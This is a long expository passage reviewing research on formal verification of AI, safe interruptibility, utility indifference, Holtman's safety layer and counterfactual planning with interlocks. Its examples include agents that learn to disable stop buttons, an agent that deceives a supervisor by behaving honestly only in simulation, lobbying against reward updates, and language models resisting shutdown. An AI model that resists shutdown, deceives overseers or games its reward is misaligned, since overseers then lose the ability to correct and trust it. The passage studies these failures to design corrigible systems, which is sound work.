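### Specifications that miss the harm

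The pharmacy's specification doesn't mention other hospitals, so the verifier would certify a plan that keeps 3,000 units in stock even if it left neighbouring hospitals with none. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally correlates with safety may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. A better planner is therefore more likely to find gaps in the specification.

A broader specification could forbid harm in general. The paper offers a definition as a starting point. An event x causes harm if

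- it leads to an outcome o that is worse than a default level, and
- some alternative event x′ would have led to a better outcome o′.

Suppose the default is that a neighbouring hospital has enough of the drug. The order for 3,000 units causes harm if it leaves that hospital short and an order for 30 would not have, but not if the hospital would have run out anyway. To apply the definition, someone has to include the neighbouring hospital in the world model, choose the default and assign values to the outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues say that doing this for a complex world is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

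Biology shows how large the challenge can be. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals in this area would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says that much of human RNA has no known function and that the proof would also involve quantum chemistry. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this point. Even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. A DNA synthesiser could provably refuse every sequence on a fixed list, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

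Defenders reply that many useful specifications are much narrower than "cause no harm". For a self-driving car, engineers can specify a safe distance from other vehicles without defining what it means for the camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Ammann's thesis suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, so that a system isn't held responsible for every existing risk. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI could generate cases where two draft specifications conflict, so that people can decide which one they meant. For example, comparing the pharmacy's rule with one that covers the whole region might produce the order for 3,000 units. Such comparisons can reveal omissions but can't prove that none remain.

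### The cost of finding proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues say that formally verifying even simple properties of software requires highly specialised work, and Ammann says that the effort has scaled poorly as systems grow. In response, the 2024 paper proposed training AI to translate existing mathematics and computer science into formal language and then prove the results. Such an AI would interact only with a proof checker, so it would have little knowledge of the outside world and no direct way to act on it.

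This objection has weakened considerably. Ammann's thesis cites two systems trained by reinforcement learning to write formal proofs, one of which reached mathematical olympiad level. Both write in Lean, which Garby and colleagues also used to check their theorem about LLMbda. AI systems have also become better at coding in general. In one test cited in the thesis, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. By 2026, ARIA thought progress was fast enough to ask teams for proofs about software in real use, though it treats whether its new projects will succeed as an open question.

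Lean's checker also makes a good training signal. As Dalrymple told ARIA, it is much harder for an AI to cheat the checker than to exploit a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

However, Lean can confirm only that a conclusion follows from its stated assumptions. It would accept the pharmacy's certificate during a strike as readily as on an ordinary day. The same is true of the plan for 3,000 units. Mathematicians can usually state a theorem in a few lines, using definitions they all accept, but a theorem about a hospital needs a long description of the hospital. Ammann's thesis recognises that as proof search improves, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and it calls for tools to help people audit them. Better proof search does help indirectly, because it makes larger and more cautious models usable.

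Some proofs will remain difficult. Undecidability results rule out a general method that settles every question about every program. Ammann also expects that an exact proof for a neural network controlling a power grid may be infeasible. Her thesis favours training a second network to serve as the certificate, as h does. A small checker would still have to confirm that the trained function satisfies the required inequalities everywhere, which is much harder for a power grid than for the pharmacy's 42 cases.

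### What people have demonstrated

The strongest results come from software. In its HACMS programme, the US defence research agency DARPA put formally verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles and had experts attack them. Ammann reports that the components held up under sustained attack, even in a manned helicopter. The specification could be precise because the attackers acted by sending data to the system. ARIA argues that the purely digital part of cybersecurity has a bounded attack surface for this reason. That bound does not cover attacks on the physical hardware, as Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge in their proposal.

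Tegmark's talk describes a smaller demonstration. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, and an automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code. They then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that never appeared in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact, very short specification, which is rare among the tasks people give to AI.

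There are no comparable results for open-ended tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a household robot, a medical adviser and an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate, but only as proposals. For the medical adviser, the world model is "a model of the human body" and the specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment, so most of the work is in defining these terms formally.

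One ARIA project on pharmaceutical supply chains falls between these extremes. Its team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the supply process and identified promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems but has not yet reported a guarantee measured in operation.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-built tools that come with proofs, but he does not regard them as a substitute for work on the safety of general AI. He argues that a developer who built only such tools could not compete with developers of generally capable systems. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this disadvantage to shrink because developers can reuse specifications and proof methods, so each new system will take less work to verify. A power company could reuse most of its model of the grid when it replaces a controller. Reuse would save much less work for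 a general assistant that takes on unfamiliar tasks every day, because it would keep needing new models and specifications.

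## Safe interruption: a property some learners have and others lack

A shield or a verifier sometimes has to override the AI system and let a backup take over. The override works with any learner, but a learner that is still training also learns from being overridden, and what it learns depends on its update rule.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot can increase its reward by staying indoors, although the outdoor job is more important. In a worse case, a robot could learn to disable its stop button.

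### Defining safe interruption

An *interruption scheme* has three parts:

- I(s), the probability with which an interruption should begin in state s
- θₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that scales this probability down at step t
- π_INT, the policy that takes over, such as "stop moving"

If π is the learner's own policy, the complete system takes action a in state s with probability

θₜI(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θₜI(s)) · π(a | s)

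With I = 0.5 in the yard and θ = 0.9, the scheme shuts the robot down 45% of the times it arrives there. The scheme changes the robot's behaviour but not its observations, so in the training data an interruption looks like an action the robot chose.

A learner is *safely interruptible* if its own policy π converges to the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. This must hold for every choice of I and π_INT, with some sequence θₜ that rises to 1, so that the system eventually obeys every interruption that I triggers. The warehouse robot fails if it learns to stay indoors, even though staying indoors earns the most reward once interruptions are counted.

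The definition matters only for systems that keep learning while people use them. If a robot does not need to keep learning, a designer could train it without interruptions, freeze its policy and then add the scheme.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total discounted reward after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move one entry a fraction α of the way towards a target:

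Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · target

The algorithms differ only in the target. If the step earned reward r and led to state s′, then

Q-learning target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the maximum over all actions a′

Sarsa target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next

In a simplified version of the warehouse with γ = 0.9, walking out to the yard earns nothing. Once there, the robot can earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The operator shuts it down immediately on half of its arrivals, and those arrivals are worth 0.

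The Q-learning target for walking outside is always 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it uses the best next action even when the operator imposes another one. The Sarsa target is 9 on half the trips and 0 on the rest, an average of 4.5. Sorting boxes forever is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going outside and the Sarsa robot learns to stay in.

The proof for Q-learning follows the same reasoning. Q-learning's target contains none of the three parts of the interruption scheme, so interruptions change how often the algorithm updates each entry but not the value that the entry approaches. As long as every entry gets enough updates, the table converges to the same values as without interruptions. Sarsa's target contains the imposed action, so its table converges to the values of the interrupted task.

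Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing only how it computes its target. Their version, *Safe Sarsa*, uses an action a′ drawn from the learner's own policy at s′, even if the system takes a different action there. Once the robot stops exploring, its own policy always picks the best action in the yard, so the target is 9 again.

For safe interruption, the property P in the general form of a guarantee is that the learner's own policy converges to the best uninterrupted behaviour. The class 𝓛 includes Q-learning and Safe Sarsa but excludes ordinary Sarsa, so the guarantee depends on the learning algorithm. Anyone who replaces the learner has to check the new update rule.

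### The conditions of the theorem

For Q-learning, Orseau and Armstrong assume that:

- the task is a finite MDP with bounded rewards, in which every state can be reached from every other
- the learning rates α for each entry add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum (α = 1/n for the nth update meets both requirements)
- the interrupted system tries every action in every state infinitely often
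- the learner's own policy explores less and less, and in the limit always picks the action with the highest value
- θₜ rises to 1

The third and fifth conditions are in tension. If the operator's button worked every time from the start, the robot might never learn what carrying boxes is worth. One solution is to slowly reduce both exploration and disobedience. On the nth visit to a state, the learner explores with probability 1/√n, and the scheme uses θ = 1 − 1/√n. The chance that the learner explores without being interrupted is then at least 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which ensures that the learner tries every action infinitely often.

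The drawback of this schedule is that the system sometimes ignores the stop button. It ignores 10% of the interruptions due on the hundredth visit to a state, and 1% on the ten-thousandth. A smaller constant lowers these rates, but they still fall only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

They also prove a result for an idealised general agent adapted from Lattimore and Hutter. This agent has a list of all computable deterministic environments. It follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random. With slightly more exploration than in the original design and θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), the average gap between its own policy's value and the best uninterrupted value tends to zero.

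Orseau and Armstrong present this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. It refutes the claim that every such agent must resist, but no computer can run this agent. The interruptions are treated as part of the agent rather than part of the environments on its list, so it plans as if it will carry out every action it chooses and therefore does not resist.

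### Off-switch experiments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) was the first well-known test of the theorem with neural networks, though it is now mainly of historical interest. In a small simulated warehouse, a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the robot in place until the episode ends. The robot can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disables the interruption.

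Two algorithms were trained for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the actions of its current policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of the deep Q-network, did not adapt to the interruptions, which is consistent with the theorem for Q-learning.

Rainbow's result depended on recording the action the robot took instead of the one it proposed. If Rainbow had recorded "left" when the interruption replaced "left" with "up", the data would have described a corridor where moving left often fails, and Q-learning takes such facts about the environment into account. The same choice arises with a shield, and the convergence proof by Alshiekh and colleagues assumes that the learner records the action it proposed. A Q-learner trained on that record will therefore adapt to the shield, which helps it find a good policy but also gives it an incentive to avoid places where the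 shield intervenes.

Leike and colleagues explained the difference between their algorithms by whether they were on-policy or off-policy. *On-policy* algorithms such as Sarsa and A2C evaluate the policy they are following, while *off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning can evaluate another one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends instead on the equation its solution satisfies in the limit. The on-policy/off-policy distinction does not predict this, since the paper's "Virtual Sarsa", which uses the same update as Safe Sarsa, is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

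They compared four algorithms, including an evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies with a high total reward. One test was a version of the off-switch warehouse. In another, the robot could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The third test gave the robot a choice between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, with a flaw in the reward function that it could exploit:

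| | Honest work | Exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

If the robot chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the robot received a reward of −3.

| Algorithm | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky | Choice in the third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Reality; exploits the flaw everywhere and is stopped |
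| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Reality; exploits the flaw everywhere and is stopped |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Simulation; exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Reality; honest in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality |

In the third test, each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The evolution strategy had in effect learned to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

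The whisky test shows a drawback of safe interruptibility. Q-learning ignores the random actions the robot takes after drinking, just as it ignores interruptions, so it does not learn to avoid damage to itself. A designer can correct this by recording the robot's proposed action after it drinks, but must then decide for each kind of disturbance whether the robot should learn from it.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy search could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt prove that any method which simply maximises total reward will take interruptions into account. This result does not rule out a modified version that ignores them.

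### Several learners at once

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extends safe interruptibility to groups of learners. It describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car can earn more reward by following too closely, which deters Adam from using his controls even though they still work.

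Using Q-learning in each car does not solve this problem. Suppose two learners each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 point if their choices match. The second learner prefers 1 but explores by choosing at random 20% of the time, so without interruptions it chooses 0 on 10% of steps. Interruptions force it to choose 1. If it is interrupted on 90% of steps, it chooses 0 on only 1% of all steps. The first learner's average reward for choosing 0 therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.01, although its own update rule ignores interruptions.

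With several learners, there may be no single best policy to converge to. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that exploration continue and that interruptions not change what a learner would learn from a given step. They prove that Q-learners meet this requirement if each has a table entry for every combination of all the learners' actions. Q-learners with entries only for their own actions can fail, as in the matching game, unless they all receive a signal when any of them has been interrupted and discard those steps.

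Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding data can distort learning. Doing so is harmless here because an interruption depends on the situation before a step, not on the step's outcome. All of these proofs assume tabular learners, and El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to later work.

### What convergence leaves out

The theorem holds only in the limit, so it doesn't give the number of steps a robot needs to stop avoiding its operator, and a real robot may wear out before it gets there.

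The exploration condition is also awkward for a safety property. The robot in the gridworld must try every action in every state infinitely often, which includes stepping on the button that disables its interruptions. In a real warehouse it would also have to try every dangerous action, and the assumption that it can always get back to every other state would fail if any of those actions caused permanent damage.

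Even after convergence, the robot is only indifferent to interruptions. If the button lay on the shortest route to the goal, the best uninterrupted policy would take the robot over it. The robot also would not prepare for an interruption it could foresee. Orseau and Armstrong mention a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, before which a robot should finish its task or put down what it is carrying. They suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

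In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats safe interruptibility as one part of *corrigibility*, which means that an advanced agent lets its creators correct their mistakes in building it. A fuller definition by Soares and colleagues, quoted in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), also requires the agent not to deceive its programmers and to tend to repair broken safety measures, neither of which Q-learning provides.

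The most important gap is that the theorem does not cover agents that plan against interruption, because it depends on keeping interruptions out of the task the learner solves. A robot whose world model includes the operator, the button and the effect of pressing it can calculate that disabling the button leads to more reward, even if it has never been interrupted. Thorstad replies that such an agent need not resist, since it may also have goals that conflict with preserving itself, such as respecting human preferences. But its compliance then depends on its goals, which no update rule guarantees. A designer can instead try to remove the incentive to resist, as Koen Holtman's safety layer does.

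Shutdown tests of language models in 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) and *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that some models kept working despite clear instructions to stop, at rates that varied greatly with the model and the setting. Thorstad cites a follow-up in which clearer instructions removed the resistance. The theorem does not cover how these models are trained, because their training does not update a table of values for a finite MDP.

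## A safety layer around a learned world model

Koen Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a safety layer for agents that plan with a world model and can therefore predict how much reward they would lose if someone pressed a stop button. Holtman expects people to make mistakes in the first version of an agent's reward function, so the layer includes an input terminal through which they can replace the function while the agent runs. The layer also changes how the agent calculates its reward, so that the agent has no direct incentive to prevent, delay or steer the replacement.

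### Compensating an agent for a change

Holtman's calculation builds on *indifference methods*, which compensate an agent for exactly what it would lose from an event, so that it gains nothing by influencing whether the event happens. The idea came from Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote the theorem on safe interruption. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would plan to seize the detonator before misbehaving. But if the AI valued an explosion exactly as much as success, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan.

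Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that triggers the explosives if X = 1. Given everything that happened before X, let U₁ be the AI's expected utility if X = 1, and U₀ its expected utility if X = 0. Armstrong leaves the utility u unchanged in worlds where X = 0. In worlds where X = 1, he replaces it with

v = u − U₁ + U₀

The average of u over those worlds is U₁, so the average of v is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀. Both outcomes have the same expected utility, so the AI gains nothing by making either more likely. The designer must be able to read and change the AI's utility function but need not understand it. Armstrong warned that an AI that redesigns itself might keep this correction and still defeat its purpose, for example by raising the utility of misbehaving in worlds where X does not happen.

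The size of the compensation matters, as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, showed with a simple model. An agent acts once, then its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and then the agent acts again. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 points, the chance of a press is 50%, and shutting down after a press earns a fixed reward c. At a cost of 1 point of normal work, the agent can deceive the programmers so that the chance of a press falls to 10%, or provoke them so that it rises to 90%. Its expected utility is then:

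| Shutdown reward c | No manipulation | Deceive | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

If the reward for shutdown, c, is too low, the agent will accept a loss to keep the button from working. If c is too high, the agent will accept a loss to get the button pressed, and an agent that cannot reach the button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough or high enough c always creates an incentive to manipulate the button. At c = 10, shutdown is worth the same as normal work, so the agent gains nothing from manipulation, however little effort it takes.

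The paper "Corrigibility" rejects adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still benefit from changing the programmers' beliefs and would search for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" misses. The paper also lists the requirements for a full solution. The agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should neither prevent nor cause a press, should build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. No proposal examined in the paper met all of these requirements.

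Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, separate three aims: making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence it, making the agent behave as if an event could never happen, and switching from one reward function to another as if the agent had not anticipated the change. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found that a naive version of indifference can fail. If the compensation equals what the agent expects once it has reached the button, the agent may still benefit from avoiding the button or from turning itself into an agent without a button. In his example, the agent accepted shutdown when avoiding the button left it slightly worse off, but he considered relying on this too brittle.

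### Two reward functions

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) developed an indifference-based stop button. His 2020 safety layer extends it to any change of reward function, using two functions at once.

The *payload reward function* describes the agent's current goal, such as "2 points for each petrol car", and people can replace it through the terminal. The *container reward function* stays fixed for the agent's whole life, and it is the function that the agent maximises. At each step it pays whatever the current payload function gives. When the payload function changes, it also pays a *balancing term*:

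V(old) − V(new)

Here V(old) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect from now on if it pursued the old function forever, and V(new) is the same for the new function.

Suppose that, from the moment of the change onward, the old function is worth 12 points and the new one is worth 5. Without the balancing term, the agent loses 7 points when people upload the new function, so it would give up as much as 7 points to stop them. The balancing term adds 12 − 5 = 7, which brings the total back to 12. The agent then gains nothing by delaying the change and would waste any effort it put into doing so.

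The term also works in the other direction. If someone uploads a function worth 1,000,000, the term subtracts 999,988, and the total is 12 again, so the agent gains nothing by tricking people into uploading a generous function. In both cases the term is fixed when the function changes, and the agent's later actions don't affect it, so the agent earns most by working for the new function straight away. To switch the agent off, people upload a payload function that rewards it for shutting down.

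For the proofs, Holtman divides the state of the world into three parts. The signal i carries the current payload function, the signal p carries the payload function from the previous step, and x is everything else, including the people and the terminal's hardware. The container reward for a step from state (i, p, x) to state (i′, p′, x′) is

R = i(x, x′) + V_p(i, p, x) − V_i(i, p, x)

where V_p and V_i are the values of pursuing p or i for ever. When nothing has changed, i equals p and the last two terms cancel.

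### What the two theorems say

Holtman's property S1 is that, in every state, the agent with the layer takes the same action as an agent that pursues the current payload function i and will never receive another. S1 holds if the signal p always equals the value of i one step earlier, a condition called C1.

The proof is an induction on the number of steps that the agent has left. Let V_sl be the value that the agent with the layer expects to collect from the container function. The induction shows that V_sl(i, p, x) = V_p(i, p, x), so that after a change the agent still expects the value of the old function. With no steps left, both sides are 0. Suppose the equation holds with n steps left. With n + 1 steps left, the value of an action is

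E[ i(x, x′) + γ V_sl(i′, p′, x′) ] + V_p(i, p, x) − V_i(i, p, x)

V_sl(i′, p′, x′) equals V_p′(i′, p′, x′) by the induction hypothesis, and p′ = i by C1. The expression in square brackets is therefore i(x, x′) + γ V_i(i′, p′, x′), which is what an agent with the permanent function i would maximise. The remaining two terms are the same for every action, so they do not affect the choice, which proves S1. The maximum of the expectation is V_i(i, p, x), which cancels the last term and leaves V_p(i, p, x), as the induction requires. Holtman extends the result to agents that run forever by letting n go to infinity, which works if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

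Property S2 is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal. To make this precise, Holtman compares two worlds that differ only in the probabilities of future signals. For example, an engineer chooses the next payload function in one world, and a coin toss determines it in the other. If S2 holds, the agent takes the same action in both.

S2 needs C1 and C2, the condition that the signals i and p affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. A sensor that reads the copy of the signal inside the agent's computer would violate C2, but a sensor on the terminal's wiring would not, because the wiring belongs to x.

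The proof uses S1 to replace the agent with one that has a permanent payload function. For that agent, C2 ensures that the value of the next state does not depend on the next signal. Summing over all possible next signals then only adds up their probabilities, which total 1 in both worlds, so the differences in probability between the engineer and the coin do not affect the result.

S2 is easy to read too broadly. It covers the signal, but not the terminal as a physical object, which an agent might still take apart for spare parts. It also does not cover everything people might do because of the signal.

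### The car factory

Holtman tested the layer in a small simulated world where an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At first, the agent's payload function gives 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The people later come to prefer electric cars and upload a function that gives −2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Without interference, they do this just after the agent's sixth action.

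At each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby against the upload. Each act of lobbying delays the upload by L steps, where L is the agent's lobbying power. With L = 1, the agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2 points, for one more step under the old function. It earns 20 points in that step instead of 10, so lobbying gains it 8 points before discounting. With the balancing term, the agent no longer loses anything from the upload, so lobbying loses it 2 points.

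The simulations compared the two agents at eight values of L from 0 to 5. The agent without the term lobbied at every tested value above 0, and at L = 2 and L = 5 it delayed the upload for all 25 steps. The agent with the term never lobbied. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on.

The layer does not protect people from their own choices. If they change their minds again and return to petrol cars despite global warming, the agent builds petrol cars. Holtman designed it this way to leave people in control.

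A second simulation, which let the people respond to a broken terminal, produced a less reassuring result. If they upload the new function and the factory still builds petrol cars, they conclude after three steps that something is wrong and sabotage the petrol machinery. The agent can lobby to delay this too. In this simulation, the agent with the layer lobbied against the upload when L was 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, even though S2 still held.

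The reason, according to S1, is that before the upload the agent plans as if it will build petrol cars for ever. It expects people to upload a new function, see no effect and wreck the machinery, so delaying the upload delays the sabotage. At the other tested powers above 0, the best plan was to wait for the upload and then lobby against the sabotage directly. The agent never did this lobbying, because the upload gave it a new goal.

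Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappeared at high powers. But lobbying also appeared as power rose from 0.3 to 0.4, so this toy world gives little reason to expect stronger agents to be safer in general.

### Letting any learner fill in the predictions

In these simulations the agents had perfect knowledge of their world from the start. Holtman's design for a learning agent replaces that knowledge with a model that a learner builds from experience. The programmers write the outer structure of the model, and the learner supplies the predictions inside it:

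P(i′, p′, X′ | i, p, X, a) = P_I(i′ | i, p, X, a) · P_X(X′ | X, a) if p′ = i, and 0 otherwise

Here X is the agent's estimate of the world outside the signals, built from its sensor readings. The learner produces P_I, which predicts the next signal from the terminal, and P_X, which predicts everything else.

This structure guarantees both conditions of the theorems, regardless of what the learner learns. The model gives probability 0 to any next state in which p′ differs from i, so C1 holds. P_X does not take i or p as inputs, so C2 holds. At each step the agent searches a fixed number of steps ahead in this model for the plan that maximises the container reward, then carries out that plan's first action. The proof of S2 therefore applies to every plan, including the one made at the first step, when the learner has no data and may be predicting at random.

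Suppose a newly switched-on agent wrongly predicts that locking the factory doors will produce 100 cars. It will lock the doors, which is useless and possibly dangerous. But its predictions about who will upload what cannot affect this choice, because they drop out of the calculation. Holtman states, without proof, that a programmer could replace P_I with the rule "the signal never changes" and get the same behaviour.

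In the general form of a learner-independent guarantee, the class 𝓛 contains every learner that produces predictions in the required format using finite time and memory. The property P is that the agent's choice does not depend on who controls the future signals, given the same current payload function and the same predictions about the rest of the world. The assumptions A are that the agent's computer runs the design correctly and that the planner searches exactly. S2 holds even if the real terminal violates C1, for example by sending random values as p, because p affects only terms that are the same for every action. It also holds under random exploration if the two agents being compared use the same random numbers.

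S2 can hold from the moment the agent is switched on because it describes only the agent's internal calculation. A rule such as "never break a vase" describes the outside world, and no learner can follow it reliably before learning what breaks vases. Because S2 doesn't cover the outside world, it is a weaker guarantee, and an agent can satisfy it and still break vases.

Ordinary Q-learning doesn't fit this design because it learns the values of actions directly, without a separate world model whose structure the programmers could fix. A table of action values that starts out random would be very unlikely to satisfy S2 exactly. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes its related designs as a natural modification of *model-based* reinforcement learning, in which the agent does learn a world model. Holtman suggests that systems without a world model could in theory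 be trained to imitate the desired behaviour, but that the training might take impractically long.

The design does not guarantee that the agent becomes competent. Holtman has not proved that, as learning continues, the agent's policy converges to the best real-world policy for its current payload function. He sees no fundamental obstacle to a proof, but it would require giving the agent unlimited memory and computing power or restricting it to a sufficiently finite world, and placing further conditions on the learner. By contrast, the theorem on safe interruption proves convergence but gives no protection at the start.

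Exact search is another demanding requirement. With three actions and 25 steps, there are 3²⁵ sequences of actions, about 850 billion, before counting the ways the world might respond. A practical planner would have to approximate, and inconsistent errors could bring back the incentive to delay the change. Suppose the planner estimates the new function at 6 when it computes the balancing term but at 5 when it plans the following steps. The term is then 12 − 6 = 6 and the total is 6 + 5 = 11, so delaying the change gains a point.

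### Counterfactual planning

The design in the 2021 paper produces the same behaviour without a balancing term. It separates the *learning world*, where the agent acts and collects data, from the *planning world*, the model it uses to choose actions. In *counterfactual planning*, the designer deliberately makes the planning world wrong in one respect, whereas most designers try to make it as accurate as possible. The agent finds the best action for this altered world and then performs it in the real one.

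The designer makes an agent indifferent to its input terminal by building a planning world in which the current payload function scores every future step, whatever arrives at the terminal. In Holtman's paperclip factory example, one action makes 10 paperclips, and another uses the agent's own machinery to upload a reward function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points per step. Suppose the agent plans two steps ahead with γ = 0.9 and can make 10 paperclips at the second step whichever action it takes first.

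| First action | Accurate planning world | Counterfactual planning world |
|---|---|---|
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 |
| Upload the huge reward function | 0 + 0.9 × 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

If the agent planned in the accurate planning world, even a 1% chance of seizing the terminal would be worth fighting the people who guard it. It plans in the counterfactual one instead, where seizing the terminal only wastes a step. Holtman says that this agent behaves exactly like the one with the 2020 layer. Because it needs no balancing term, it also avoids errors from estimating that term inconsistently.

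He draws planning worlds as diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's actions through some event to its reward, the agent is indifferent to that event. A designer can therefore create indifference by removing or redirecting arrows. The challenge is to keep the agent useful, because removing every arrow to the reward would make it indifferent to everything.

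The same method gives an agent three *interlocks*, mechanisms that stop a machine under set conditions. In the real world, the agent stops if any of these is true:

- someone has pressed the stop button
- the agent has run for longer than a time limit T_max
- U, the total discounted reward that the agent expects in its planning world, exceeds a limit U_max

The time limit helps if the people who should press the button no longer can. The limit on U is meant to stop an agent whose power grows too fast for people to react. Following the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Holtman treats power as the ability to achieve intended effects, whether it comes from intelligence, money or anything else. If a factory agent that usually expects 50,000 points suddenly expects 50 million, the interlock stops it before it carries out the new plan. But the expected total comes from the learned model, so the interlock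 could fail to trigger if the model underestimates the agent's power.

The interlocks have no effect in the planning world. Suppose the agent predicts that someone will press the button at step 5. In its planning world, it keeps making paperclips afterwards, so guarding the button would only reduce the number it makes.

Holtman's agent chooses actions by maximising reward in a planning world where the interlocks stop nothing, and the real agent just carries out the chosen action. Holtman argues that people confuse these two agents when they object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the interlocks limit its reward and would remove them. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone must produce resistance, but it assumes that the planning world leaves out the effects of the interlocks, which is harder to ensure with a learned model.

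### Finding the off switch inside a learned model

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in a discussion with Holtman. He pictured the world model of an AGI as a huge network of concepts that the system learns from scratch and keeps revising. If the designers knew which node meant "I get turned off", they could block every inference that passes through it. But Byrnes did not know how they could find the node reliably. The system might also reinvent the concept after they deleted it, or it might have four unconnected ways of thinking about it, all of which they would need to find.

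Holtman replied that nobody has to search the learned part. The programmers write the large-scale structure of the planning world by hand, including the rule that the agent keeps choosing actions at every step. The learner controls only the predictions inside that structure. It may learn exactly where the button is, who might press it and when, but in the planning world, pressing the button does not affect the agent's ability to act.

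Byrnes also asked how this differs from installing an off switch and not telling the AGI about it. Holtman pointed out that a curious agent would probably discover the switch, and safety would then depend on what it did next. His design allows the agent to know about the switch from the beginning.

This reply solves the problem as Byrnes first posed it, but wrong predictions by the learner can bring back some of the difficulty. In Holtman's example, the learner wrongly predicts that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy the paperclip factory. The agent would then have a strong reason to protect the button from being pressed, even though the hand-written structure is intact.

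The planner tests possible actions by giving them to the learned model as inputs. Holtman describes a less obvious failure in which the model ignores these inputs and instead predicts what the agent's own computer will do. Such a model could match every past observation, because the computer chose all the past actions. But if the simulated computer includes the stop mechanism, pressing the button has consequences in the planning world after all. Random exploration makes this failure less likely, because it produces actions that are hard to predict with a model of the computer. A preference for simple models also makes it less likely, but neither measure rules it out.

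Holtman therefore requires *reasonable learning*, meaning that after some time the model's predictions are close enough to the real environment for every combination of state and action. Nobody can test every combination in a complex environment. He also advises starting the agent with a model that is already good, because an early model could wrongly predict that there is a bomb under the button.

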